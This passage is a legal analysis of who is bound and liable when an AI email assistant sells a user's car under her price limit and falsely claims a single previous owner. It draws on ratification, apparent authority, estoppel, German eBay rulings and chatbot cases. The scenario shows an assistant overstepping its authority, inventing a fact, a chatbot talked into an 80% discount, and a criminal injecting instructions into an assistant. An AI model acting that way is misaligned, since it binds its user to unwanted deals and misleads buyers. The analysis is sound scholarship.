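Nothing on the cheque, however, hints at the single-owner statement, which is material because it could expose Ana to a claim from Ben. Under Section 2314 of the California Civil Code, a person may rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. Page makes an exception for people who have relied on the ratification in good faith, and Ben might qualify if he had since sold his old car. Rescission could let Ana escape an $800 loss because her own assistant lied to Ben, which would be perverse. A court could avoid that by treating her refusal to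 read the emails as acceptance of whatever they contained.

Many users will fall between these endings. If Ana reads only the assistant's summary, "Sold to Ben for $8,200, pickup Saturday", she will know the price but not the false statement. Once she reads the full thread or Ben complains, she has to choose whether to keep the money. If she keeps it, she will find it hard to claim she didn't know.

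A principal who repeatedly ignores an agent's conduct may also be found to have approved it. Proskauer describes a federal appeal about USA Funds, a student-loan company that accepted payments from debt collectors working on its behalf. The court found evidence that USA Funds had consented to the collectors' calling practices, and held that a jury could find ratification because the company had not taken steps to stop them. A shop owner is in a similar position if she knows that her AI sales assistant keeps breaking its discount limits and she keeps the revenue.

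### Does Ana know what the assistant read?

A court could avoid these problems by treating everything the assistant read as known to Ana. Agency law has such a rule for human agents. § 5.03 imputes to the principal notice of facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties, with exceptions such as when the agent is working against the principal. A digest of legal rules on Trans-Lex gives a broader rule: where liability depends on a state of mind, proving that state of mind in either the principal or the agent is enough.

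Imputing an agent's knowledge to its principal assumes that the agent can know things. In *Quoine*, Singapore's Court of Appeal declined to impute a program's "knowledge" to its user and considered the programmer's instead. Imputation faces a more basic objection in ratification, which applies to human agents as well. California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, quotes a decision that the principal must know the material facts, particularly what the supposed agent did. An agent who exceeds her authority nearly always knows what she did, so if her knowledge counted as the principal's, this requirement would nearly always be met and would protect almost no one.

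For other purposes, it makes sense to treat Ana as having been told what the assistant read. Suppose Ben writes that he will collect the car on Saturday and needs both keys, and the assistant agrees. Ana shouldn't be able to say on Saturday that nobody told her, because Ben wrote to her own address and she had chosen to let software deal with her mail. UETA § 15 supports this, since an electronic message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt is enough to make Ben's message effective, but it doesn't show that Ana approved of her assistant's reply.

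Proving what she knew may be difficult. If the assistant opens her messages, a mail program's "read" marker is weak evidence that she read them herself. What the assistant reported to her and what she typed in response would be better evidence.

### Can Ana ratify an email signed "Ana"?

Ratification developed for agents who exceed their authority while openly representing someone. As far as Ben could see, Ana's assistant represented nobody, and it signed her name. Two old English rules seem to prevent her from ratifying what it did.

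In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v Durant* (1901), the House of Lords held that a principal cannot ratify a contract that the agent did not profess to make for anyone else. Rochvarg (1989) recounts the facts in *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals*. Keighley, Maxsted authorised a man named Roberts to buy wheat at a certain price. He couldn't get it at that price, so he agreed to buy it from Durant for more, in his own name and without mentioning a principal. The firm then agreed to the purchase and told him to arrange delivery. When the price of wheat dropped, the firm backed out. Durant sued the firm and lost.

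The eight judges gave separate opinions and did not agree on a single reason. Several feared that contracts would come to depend on an agent's secret intentions. Lord Robertson thought that ratification presupposes someone who is "already in appearance the contractor". Rochvarg criticises the rule, pointing out that an undisclosed principal can enforce a contract, and be sued on it, if he authorised it beforehand. If later approval is equivalent to earlier authority, it should not matter that the agent kept quiet about the principal.

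The rule has little bearing on Ana's case. Durant thought he was selling to Roberts, and ratification would have given him a party he had never heard of. Ben thinks he is buying from Ana because her name is at the bottom of the email, so nobody has to guess at the assistant's secret intentions. She is already in appearance the contractor, to use Lord Robertson's words, and if she approves the sale, Ben gets the contract he expected.

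The second rule is that a person cannot ratify a forgery of their own signature. In *Brook v Hook* (1871), the majority refused to let a man ratify a forgery of his name on a promissory note. The English Court of Appeal combined the two rules in the early 1930s, in *Greenwood v. Martins Bank*. Greenwood's wife had forged his signature on 44 cheques worth £410. When he found out, he said nothing to the bank for eight months, at her request. Lord Justice Scrutton held that Greenwood could not have ratified the cheques, since a forger does not profess to sign as an agent. But Greenwood still lost, because the court did not allow him to prove the forgery. His wife had since died, and his silence had deprived the bank of its chance to sue her.

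On this reasoning, an assistant that writes as Ana purports to be her rather than to act for her. The distinction is logical but rather artificial, and a later English judge gave it little weight. In the High Court case *English v English & Anor* (2010), a widow's son had taken out loans secured on her bungalow, using documents that bore forgeries of her signature. She learned of the loans, sold the bungalow and had her solicitors pay the lender about £123,000 without protest. When she tried to recover the money, the judge held that she had ratified the loans. The son had presented the documents as binding on her, and it made no difference whether they carried a forged signature or one that he had openly but wrongly added on her behalf.

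The judge treated the widow's repayment of the whole debt from the sale of her home as approval. He would not have treated her earlier promise of one payment and arrangement of another as enough, because she might have been a mother helping her son. The *Bills of Exchange Act, 1882*, which covers cheques and similar instruments but not the sale of a car, keeps the old distinction by preserving ratification only for an unauthorised signature "not amounting to a forgery".

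The assistant also probably did not forge anything. Greenwood's wife had no permission to sign his name, whereas Ana gave her assistant access to her account so that it could write to buyers as her. It just did not have permission to accept $8,200. It was more like an employee who is allowed to sign the firm's letters and agrees to a bad price in one of them. *Brook v Hook* would be a much closer comparison if a thief had taken over the account and sold the car.

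American law allows ratification in more cases. The Restatement (Second) of Agency generally required the actor to purport to act for someone, but a comment that the California court quoted in *Rakestraw* let people ratify an impersonator's acts. Section 4.03 of the current Restatement goes further and allows ratification if the actor either acted as an agent or purported to do so. DeMott explains the change by the importance of consent, since an undisclosed principal should be free to choose whether to approve the act. A human assistant who bargained as Ana, at Ana's request, would satisfy § 4.03 without mentioning that she was an assistant.

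Software fits the section less easily. The Restatement excludes programs from being agents, so Ana's assistant did not act as one, and it never claimed to be one. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case in which a court refused to find ratification on similar grounds. The court held that four companies could not have ratified a marketing firm's unlawful text message because the firm neither was nor purported to be their agent. Section 4.01 causes a similar difficulty because it defines ratification as approval of an act "done by another", which would not cover the assistant's act if the assistant is only Ana's tool.

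It would be strange if Ana could approve the work of a human impersonator but not of her own software. A court could apply § 4.03 by analogy, or treat her approval as a new agreement. If she writes to Ben on Thursday, "See you Saturday, I'll bring the papers", she is promising to sell him the car for $8,200, whoever wrote the earlier emails. English lawyers call something similar adoption, which is a new contract and needs new promises from both sides.

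The date of the contract depends on whether Ana ratified the sale or needed a new agreement. Ratification would bind Ben from Tuesday, when the assistant accepted his offer, while a new agreement would bind him only once he and Ana had both assented to it. If he had learned about the assistant on Wednesday and written that he no longer wanted the car, and a new agreement were needed, Ana's message on Thursday would be only an offer, which he could refuse. The American rule on withdrawal would free him even if her message were an attempt to ratify, but under the English rule a valid ratification would still bind him from Tuesday.

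## When the other side can rely on appearances

If Ana rejects the sale as soon as she reads the thread, Ben can still argue that she let him believe he had a deal. Agency law protects such beliefs through apparent authority and estoppel. Both doctrines work well when the third party knows that a representative is involved, but Ben doesn't know that one is.

### Apparent authority

Under § 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, apparent authority is the power to bind a principal that comes from a third party's reasonable belief that the person he is dealing with has authority to act for her. That belief must be traceable to the principal's "manifestations", meaning her words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) notes that actual authority also depends on a reasonable belief, but the agent's rather than the third party's. Ana's private instructions therefore don't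 affect apparent authority unless Ben knows about them.

Because the belief must be traceable to the principal, agents cannot create their own authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If a stranger tells Ben that he is selling the car for Ana, Ben has no claim against her, however convincing the stranger is. If Ana herself tells Ben that her cousin is handling the sale, the cousin has apparent authority, and under § 3.11 it lasts until Ben can no longer reasonably believe that the cousin has her authority. If Ana dismisses her cousin that evening and nobody tells Ben, she could still have to honour a deal the cousin makes with him the next morning.

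An email address alone may not give its user apparent authority to bind a company. *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) describes a federal case in Massachusetts in which CSX, a seller of disused railcars, sued Recovery Express over an arrangement it had made with Albert Arillotta. The court held that an email from a company's domain did not, by itself, give the sender this authority. Even interns, who usually can't make contracts for a company, have company addresses. A personal address like Ana's is stronger evidence of who is writing, but it is weak evidence of what a representative may agree to.

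A company that puts a chatbot on its website does much more to make customers believe the bot has authority. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the company's branding and the bot's official customer-service role invite customers to rely on it, and that customers can't check what it has permission to promise. Her main example comes from a February 2026 Reddit post about a small British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then repeatedly raise it, up to 80%. The bot generated a coupon code, but the ordering system rejected it. The customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

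A customer could reasonably believe that a shop's chatbot may offer 10% off, because shops often do. Probably no one could honestly believe that this owner had agreed to 80%, especially after the system had refused the code. Hinojosa also thinks that businesses should not be able to escape liability through boilerplate disclaimers. That is sensible when the disclaimer is buried in the terms of use. But a notice beside the chat window saying that staff must confirm every discount is also something the company has told its customers, and they can't reasonably ignore it.

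It is less clear what a private user communicates by connecting an assistant to her email. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz lists this among the unsettled questions about consumers' agents. If Ana writes to Ben, "My AI assistant will agree a price with you", she has told him that it has authority, and she can't rely on her secret $9,000 limit. If Ana tells him nothing and the assistant introduces itself, Ben has only its claim and the fact that it is writing from her address. He could reasonably infer that Ana gave it access. A court might accept this as enough to bind her to a sale of the car she had advertised, but would be unlikely to accept it for her trailer.

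### Estoppel

Estoppel prevents people from denying something they led others to rely on. Under § 2.05 of the Restatement, a person can be liable to a third party even if she never indicated that anyone had authority to act for her. The third party must have justifiably made a detrimental change in position because he believed the transaction was on her account. She must also have caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.

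The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a federal appeals court's decision about a hacked email account, recounts a 1945 Ohio case that illustrates this. A company in Cincinnati couldn't staff its car park one day, so it blocked the entrance with a log and left. A seventeen-year-old boy then posed as the attendant. Ms Luken, who had parked there for two years, noticed nothing unusual and gave him her keys. He took her car for a joyride and crashed it. The company didn't know the boy was there, but the court held that its failure to secure the car park could prevent it from denying that he was its attendant, if Ms Luken had relied on appearances in good faith and with reasonable care.

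A shop is in a similar position if it forgets to switch off an old chatbot and the bot keeps taking orders at last year's prices. Ana would be too if she saw on Tuesday night that her assistant had promised Ben the car, knew Ben was about to sell his old one, and didn't correct him.

But to use estoppel, Ben would have to show that he lost something by relying on the emails. Looking forward to a cheap car would not be enough. Section 2.03 has no such requirement for apparent authority, although the Ninth Circuit's instruction does. American courts also disagree about when carelessness is enough. The Sixth Circuit noted that some later Ohio decisions required the supposed principal to have known about the impostor or presented him as an agent.

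### Ben thinks he is writing to Ana

On Tuesday, Ben did not know that the seller had an agent and mistakenly thought the seller was writing to him. He had no belief about anyone's authority to accept $8,200, so on a literal reading § 2.03 cannot apply.

Nor is Ana an undisclosed principal, because Ben knows exactly whose car he is buying. It is the assistant he has never heard of.

The rules on undisclosed principals still give Ben a useful argument. Under § 2.06(2), an undisclosed principal may not rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party who knew about the principal would reasonably have expected. If Ana had sent a friend to sell the car as if it were his own, her secret price limit would not have protected her from a buyer who had never heard of her. It would be odd if the same limit protected her from Ben, who saw her name on every email.

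Courts could fill the gap in several ways. The most direct is attribution, which treats the AI agent's acts as Ana's own. This is probably the result under UETA in most American states. Ben then doesn't need to have believed anything about an agent, because legally he was dealing with Ana.

A court could also apply apparent authority by analogy. It would ask whether Ben reasonably believed that Ana herself was writing, rather than that someone had authority to write for her, and whether his belief was traceable to her. Ana never told Ben that she wrote her own emails, but she connected the assistant to her account and let it answer buyers in her name, and he saw the result. Like attribution, this approach would hold her to the assistant's emails but not to a thief's.

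Estoppel would protect Ben even if Ana had only been careless, but he would have to prove a loss. It would be too weak as the only remedy, because Ana could cancel any bargain she disliked as long as she objected before he had spent money or given up another car.

### Acting under another's name in German law

German courts call this situation *Handeln unter fremdem Namen* (acting under another's name). They first ask whom the other party thought he was dealing with. A hotel that takes cash in advance may not care whether a guest has given his real name, in which case the contract is with the guest. But if the other party wants to deal with the real bearer of the name and is deceived about who is acting, the courts apply the rules of agency by analogy, even if the person who used the name never meant to represent anybody.

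Under those rules, the contract binds the bearer of the name if she authorised it beforehand or approved it later. It can also bind her because of appearances, in either of two situations:

- In tolerated authority (*Duldungsvollmacht*), she knows that someone else is acting for her and lets it happen, and the other party may reasonably conclude that she has authorised it.
- In apparent authority (*Anscheinsvollmacht*), she doesn't know, but could have discovered and prevented it with proper care, and the other party may assume that she knows and approves. This usually requires the conduct to have gone on for some time and with some frequency.

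Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) applied these rules to an eBay account on 11 May 2011 (VIII ZR 289/09). *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011) concerned a complete set of used bar and bistro fittings, which appeared for sale on 3 March 2008 at a starting price of one euro. The next day the claimant entered a maximum bid of €1,000. A day later, while the claimant was the highest bidder, someone withdrew the listing. He valued the fittings at €33,820 and sued the account holder for €32,820, the value less his bid.

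She said that her fiancé had put up the listing without her knowledge. The courts accepted that he had come across her login details by chance and used them while she was away. The listing gave his email address and mobile number, but the BGH held that bidders would still have regarded her as the seller, because the account was hers. The claimant had therefore reasonably thought he was dealing with her, but he lost in all three courts.

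She had neither authorised the sale nor approved it later. She had not tolerated it, since she hadn't given her fiancé the password and didn't know what he was doing. There was no apparent authority, because he had never used her account before and she had no reason to expect him to.

The claimant argued that she should be liable simply because she hadn't protected her password. He could point to a 2009 decision of the same court, also described in Schneider's *Die rechtsgeschäftliche Haftung für den Accountmissbrauch im Internet*, a study of liability for the misuse of online accounts. In that case a man's wife had used his eBay account to offer an imitation Cartier necklace. The BGH held that an account holder who fails to keep his login details safe can be liable for trademark infringements as if he had committed them himself.

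But the BGH refused to extend that rule to contracts. Tort law gives priority to the victim, whose rights someone has infringed without asking. In contract law, German statutes make the person who deals with a representative bear the risk that the representative lacks authority. The court would shift that risk to the account holder only if the other party could also assume that the account holder knew and approved of what was happening. A password didn't justify this assumption, because passwords were too easy to steal under the security standards of both 2008 and 2011.

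eBay's terms made members liable for "all activities" on their accounts, but this didn't help the claimant either. The terms were a contract between eBay and each member, so bidders could not directly rely on them. The BGH added that if the clause did give rights to bidders, it would be invalid, because it would expose account holders to unlimited liability even for misuse they could not have prevented.

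Schneider criticises the use of apparent authority in such cases, for a reason that also applies to Ben. Apparent authority assumes three people, but the buyer sees only two. He thinks he is dealing with the seller herself, so he has no opinion about her representative's powers. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the representative has acted often enough for the buyer to rely on him. Schneider would replace the doctrine with a separate rule for account misuse. That rule would depend on how secure the account is and whether its holder was at fault, and would not require repeated use.

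The BGH had moved in that direction in 2006, in a case about a sixteen-year-old girl who accepted reverse-charge calls on her mother's telephone. The court agreed that the usual criteria did not fit an anonymous mass service. A subscriber could be liable after a single call if she had failed to take reasonable precautions. But the mother did not have to pay, because the precautions then available were inadequate. In 2011 the court did not adopt this approach for eBay.

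### What changes when the holder hands over access

Unlike the woman in the eBay case, Ana gave her assistant access to her account so that it could write to buyers under her name. If the assistant were a person, German law would treat this as at least tolerated authority, because Ana knew it was writing as her and wanted it to continue, and Ben could reasonably take the emails as hers.

Ana could reply that she tolerated only sales at $9,000 or more. German law on signed blanks offers a good answer. Suppose someone signs a cheque, leaves the amount open and gives it to a friend, who fills in more than they agreed. Schneider explains that German lawyers generally hold the signer to the higher amount if he handed over the cheque deliberately. This applies even if the friend filled it in before passing it on, so that the recipient may not realise anyone but the signer was involved. An email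 account connected to an assistant is much like a pad of signed blanks, and the $9,000 limit is like the agreement about the amount.

German lawyers may not need the analogy for software. The law firm HÄRTING's *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping* treats AI as a kind of tool, whose statements the law attributes to whoever uses it. But the firm thinks a user could conceivably cancel a contract if the system went beyond the limits she had set. That could let Ana cancel a contract that would probably bind her in the United States. She would normally have to compensate the other side for relying on the contract, as German law requires of people who cancel because of their own mistake.

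UVS Vorarlberg (2004), an Austrian administrative tribunal, took a similarly strict view of shared logins in a case about an administrative penalty. A man said he had given his eBay login to a friend, who then offered an animal skin for sale. The tribunal held that the man still counted as the seller because bidders could identify only him. The case did not concern a contract, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a bidder could claim the skin.

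### Hijacked accounts and agents

A criminal might steal Ana's password and write the emails himself, or he might send her assistant a message containing instructions that it obeys. In both cases, a stranger causes Ben to receive an email from Ana's address. In the second case, though, software that Ana chose wrote and sent the email, using permissions she gave it.

American courts have not settled who bears the loss when someone hijacks an AI agent, but have decided many cases about hacked email, most of them involving misdirected payments. In *Beau Townsend*, one Ford dealer agreed to buy twenty Explorers from another for about $736,000. A hacker had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager. The hacker hid the buyer's messages from the manager and used the manager's real address to ask the buyer to wire the money to a logistics company's account in Texas. The buyer paid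 and collected the cars, and the hacker emptied the account.

The trial court ordered the buyer to pay again, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It called for a trial to determine who was best placed to prevent the fraud, and suggested that the loss might be divided according to fault. It borrowed the idea partly from rules on forged cheques, under which a person whose carelessness contributes to the loss may have to bear it. It also relied on § 2.05 and the car park case. If the seller had failed to take ordinary care of its email system, it could be liable for the buyer's reasonable reliance on the hacker's messages.

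In practice, courts often blame the person who paid without making a telephone call:

- Proskauer's *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Dev. Corp.* (2025) describes a California case in which an impostor posed as the plaintiff's lawyer and had a $475,000 settlement wired to himself. The restaurant that had settled the claim had to pay again. According to Mealey's *Panel Affirms $475K Judgment For Personal Injury Plaintiff In Wire Fraud ‘Scam’* (2025), the appeals court found warning signs that the restaurant's side should have noticed, and none that should have alerted the plaintiff.
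- In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), a company posted $267,658.50 in cheques to a new payee in Florida and bore the whole loss. The intended recipient used a Yahoo account with shared passwords, which the trial judge thought commercially unreasonable, but nobody had proved that this contributed to the fraud.
- The Ohio Court of Appeals' *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026) went against a buyer even though the false bank details came from the seller's real email address. The seller was in Maryland. The account was in New Mexico and in the name of a woman with whom the buyer's office administrator had never dealt in 17 or 18 years of business with the seller. The court left open whether Ohio should adopt the rule about who was best placed to discover the fraud, since the seller hadn't challenged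 it.

The person owed the money can also bear the loss. The Sixth Circuit cites a Virginia case in which the plaintiff's lawyer learned that someone was trying to divert a $63,000 settlement to a London bank account but did not warn the defendant. Two days later, the defendant received a similar request from the lawyer's own email address and paid. The court held that the defendant did not have to pay again.

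These decisions suggest that if a criminal manipulated Ana's assistant into telling Ben to pay $8,200 into a stranger's account, Ben would probably still have to pay Ana, because the unfamiliar name should have prompted him to call her. His position would be better if the account appeared to be in Ana's name, or if she had already seen her assistant send false bank details to another buyer and had left it running. He might still struggle to prove that her carelessness contributed to the loss, because Ana or the assistant's developer would hold the records of what it read and did.

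The payment cases don't settle whether Ben has a contract, because in those cases a debt already existed and the court only had to decide whether the payment had discharged it. Suppose instead that the criminal makes the assistant offer Ben the car for $7,500 if he pays a deposit that day, and he accepts. Under the German eBay decision, Ana's carelessness about access would not be enough to bind her to the sale. Section 2.05 could make her liable for that carelessness, at least up to what Ben lost.

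But Ana deliberately let the assistant write as her, which goes beyond carelessness about access. She is like someone who gives a signed blank cheque to a friend, whom a swindler then tricks into filling it in. The signer, not the recipient of the cheque, chose the friend. By that reasoning, Ana should bear the risk if nothing in the emails warned Ben. The argument is weaker if she had taken every reasonable precaution and even the developer could not have stopped the attack.

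### Does this bind users to anything an agent says?

The requirement of reasonable belief is meant to keep apparent authority from binding a user to any nonsense her assistant writes. If Ana's assistant agreed to sell Ben the car for $1, Ben could not reasonably think that Ana meant it, just as the customer with the 80% coupon could not reasonably think that the shop's owner had agreed to it.

A strange message can have the same effect. If an email accepts $8,200 and then offers Ben the car free in return for a poem, he should ask what is going on before he sends any money. But many people use AI to draft messages that they then read and approve, so Ben can't conclude that Ana hasn't agreed to the price just because an email sounds as if AI wrote it or arrives at four in the morning.

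The requirement that the other side's belief be reasonable protects users less when an assistant writes as them. Suppose Ana had advertised the car at $10,000 and the assistant accepted $6,500. If Ben knew he was dealing with a representative, such a large discount might make him wonder whether it had exceeded its authority. If he thought he was dealing with Ana, he could reasonably suppose that she needed the money or wanted to sell quickly, since an owner may sell her car at any price she likes. An assistant that writes in Ana's name can therefore commit her to worse bargains than one that says it represents her.

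## Who pays for false statements and unauthorised deals

Whether Ana must pay for a loss Ben suffers is a separate question from whether she has a contract with him. Contract damages give Ben what he would have had if the deal had gone as promised. Damages for a false statement come from tort, the law of civil wrongs, and usually put him where he would be if nobody had made the statement.

Suppose Ana's car would be worth $9,000 with one previous owner but is worth $7,800 because it has had two. Ben paid $8,200. In tort his loss is $400, the price less the car's real value. If Ana promised him a one-owner car, his loss in contract is $1,200, the $9,000 that car would have been worth less the $7,800 his car is worth.

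### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to its chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct rule.

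An employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it, whether it came from a chatbot or an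 ordinary page.

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim, but Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. That required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. He accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full price to fly at such short notice.

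He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but Rivers used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to a slip in the arithmetic.)

Rivers said he was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Yet the award is roughly what they would have received if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer. The two measures coincided because he treated the reduced fare as the market value of the flights, but they differ by $800 for Ben's car.

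The decision also leaves most agency questions open. Rivers did not consider whether the chatbot had authority to promise a refund, or whether Moffatt had a contract for one. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might have had a contractual defence. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not say what precautions would have been enough. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Such rulings set no precedent, although Deneys' *Company is liable for chatbot miscommunications, holds Canadian tribunal* notes that they may persuade other courts.

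### Decisions since Moffatt

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, had wrongly described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the claimant, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, nothing else on the website had ever described the two directors as specialists, although it had advertised other doctors' specialist qualifications. The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* (2026) explains. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA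 Piper knew of no similar American decision at that point.

Two weeks later a Munich court (LG München I, 2026) applied the same idea to Google. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), the search engine's AI-written summaries had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content rather than search results, so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines and hosts of other people's material. Both German cases support the view that an operator is responsible for what its software says, but they concerned orders to stop making false statements, so the courts did not have to calculate anyone's loss.

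A Chinese court took a different approach in December 2025. A user had asked a general-purpose AI application about university admissions and received wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the application's replies affirmed the information, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court did not regard the application as the provider's agent, representative or messenger. It held that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise because such systems are so unpredictable. It also found that the provider had displayed prominent warnings and taken the usual technical precautions, and that the user had suffered no actual harm.

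The facts explain much of the difference. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's own fares, whereas the Chinese user asked a general-purpose system about somebody else's campus and then sued over a promise that no company would plausibly make. But the Chinese court's point about unpredictability could apply to a sensible answer too, and would have weakened Moffatt's claim. It does little to weaken Ben's, because he can't discount the single-owner statement as the output of an unreliable machine if he thinks Ana wrote it.

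### What Ana knew about the car's owners

If Ana had typed the false statement herself, her liability in tort would depend mainly on what she knew. It would be fraud if she meant Ben to rely on the statement and either knew it was false or did not care whether it was true. It would be negligent misrepresentation if she believed it but had not taken reasonable care to check. It would be innocent if she had good reason to believe it, for instance because the dealer who sold her the car as new had hidden an earlier sale. An innocent misrepresentation about something important generally lets the buyer return the car and get his money back, but usually gives him no damages in tort.

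When an AI assistant writes the email, the person who knows the truth may not know what the email says. If Ana bought the car second-hand, she knows that "one owner" is false, but she may never have seen those words. The email is attributed to her, but that doesn't show that she meant to deceive anyone, so her knowledge of the car's history is probably not enough for fraud. It would be enough if she had told the assistant to advertise a single owner, or had read the thread before Ben paid and let him go ahead. Ben might also prove recklessness if she had already seen the assistant invent a service history for another buyer and had left it running.

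Negligence fits the ordinary case better. A court could ask whether Ana gave the assistant the car's papers, told it not to guess, or checked its factual claims before Ben paid. It might expect less of her than of an airline. Rivers based Air Canada's duty on a commercial relationship, but American law commonly imposes the duty on people with a financial interest in the transaction, which would include a private seller.

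Ben's claim would be easier if Ana had used a human agent. Under § 7.08 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is vicariously liable (liable for someone else's wrong) for an agent's tort in dealing with a third party if the agent's acts with apparent authority amount to the tort or help to conceal it. If Ana's friend had lied to Ben about the owners while openly selling the car for her, Ana might have to pay even if she had chosen the friend carefully and knew nothing of the lie. The friend would be liable as well.

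Ana can't be vicariously liable for the assistant, because vicarious liability requires someone else to have committed a tort, and software can't commit one. She can still be directly liable for her own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising it. *Moffatt* is a case of direct liability, because Rivers asked what care Air Canada had taken.

Suppose Ana had chosen a well-tested assistant, given it the car's papers and told it to state only what they contained, and it still invented the single owner. A claim for negligence would fail. She would have had to pay if a carefully chosen human agent had told the same lie, so she would be better off for having used software. DLA Piper reads *Moffatt* and the Hamm decision as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for chatbots on their own websites. Strict liability would remove that advantage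 for businesses. This reading goes a little beyond *Moffatt*, where Rivers did find a lack of care, though he needed very little evidence.

For the sale of a car, contract law may let the buyer recover anyway. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on which American states base their rules for sales of goods, a seller's statement of fact about the goods becomes a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not intend to give a warranty or know that the statement is false, and the rule covers private sellers. So if the email counts as Ana's and the sale binds her, Ben can claim the full $1,200 without proving that she was dishonest or careless. He needs tort law mainly when there is no contract or the false statement never became part of it.

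### If the sale does not bind Ana

Suppose there was no false statement and the car is worth $9,000. Ben's price of $8,200 is $800 below its value. If the sale binds Ana, she loses that $800. If she is not bound because the assistant broke her price limit, Ben loses the $800 bargain and anything he has spent in the meantime, such as $150 for a mechanic's inspection.

If a friend had openly sold the car for Ana without the power to bind her, Ben could claim against the friend. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, anyone who purports to make a contract for another person gives an implied warranty of authority, a promise that she has the power to bind that person. If she lacks it, she owes the third party damages, including the benefit he expected from the deal, even if she honestly misread her instructions. The friend would owe Ben $800 for the lost benefit but probably not the $150 for the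 inspection, since he would have paid that even if the sale had gone through.

The friend could avoid this liability by telling Ben that she did not guarantee her authority. She would also owe nothing if Ben knew she had no authority, or if Ana ratified the sale. If Ana's own conduct had given the friend apparent authority, the contract would bind Ana and Ben would not need the warranty.

An AI assistant can't make the implied promise or pay for breaking it. Ben has even less protection when the assistant writes as Ana, because he doesn't know there is a representative whose authority he might want guaranteed. If neither Ana nor the assistant's developer bears the $800, Ben will. A court might give him a partial remedy through estoppel if Ana had carelessly let him rely on the emails. If it compensated only his reliance, he would recover the $150 but not the value of the bargain.

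Ben faces this gap only if a court borrows agency law's limits on authority and finds no substitute for § 6.10. If the court instead attributes the emails to Ana, the sale binds her.

### What the developer owes Ana and Ben

If the sale binds Ana, she will want the developer to cover her loss, but the contract she accepted when she signed up will probably make that difficult. Terms for AI services commonly make users responsible for checking outputs and for activity on their accounts, disclaim warranties and cap the company's liability. If her terms set the cap at $100, she would bear $700 of the loss even after proving that the assistant was defective, unless consumer law overrode the cap. She might also have agreed to reimburse the company for claims that others bring over her use of the assistant.

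Ben never accepted those terms, so they don't limit his rights. But he has no contract with the developer, and courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss between strangers.

Product liability offers him little more. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, often without proof of carelessness, but it mainly covers injury and property damage. American courts generally don't use it to compensate people for a bad bargain. An AI assistant also may not count as a product. The Hangzhou court held that generative AI was a service because it has no stable quality to inspect against a standard. It added that strict liability would burden providers excessively and hinder innovation. The user therefore had to prove fault.

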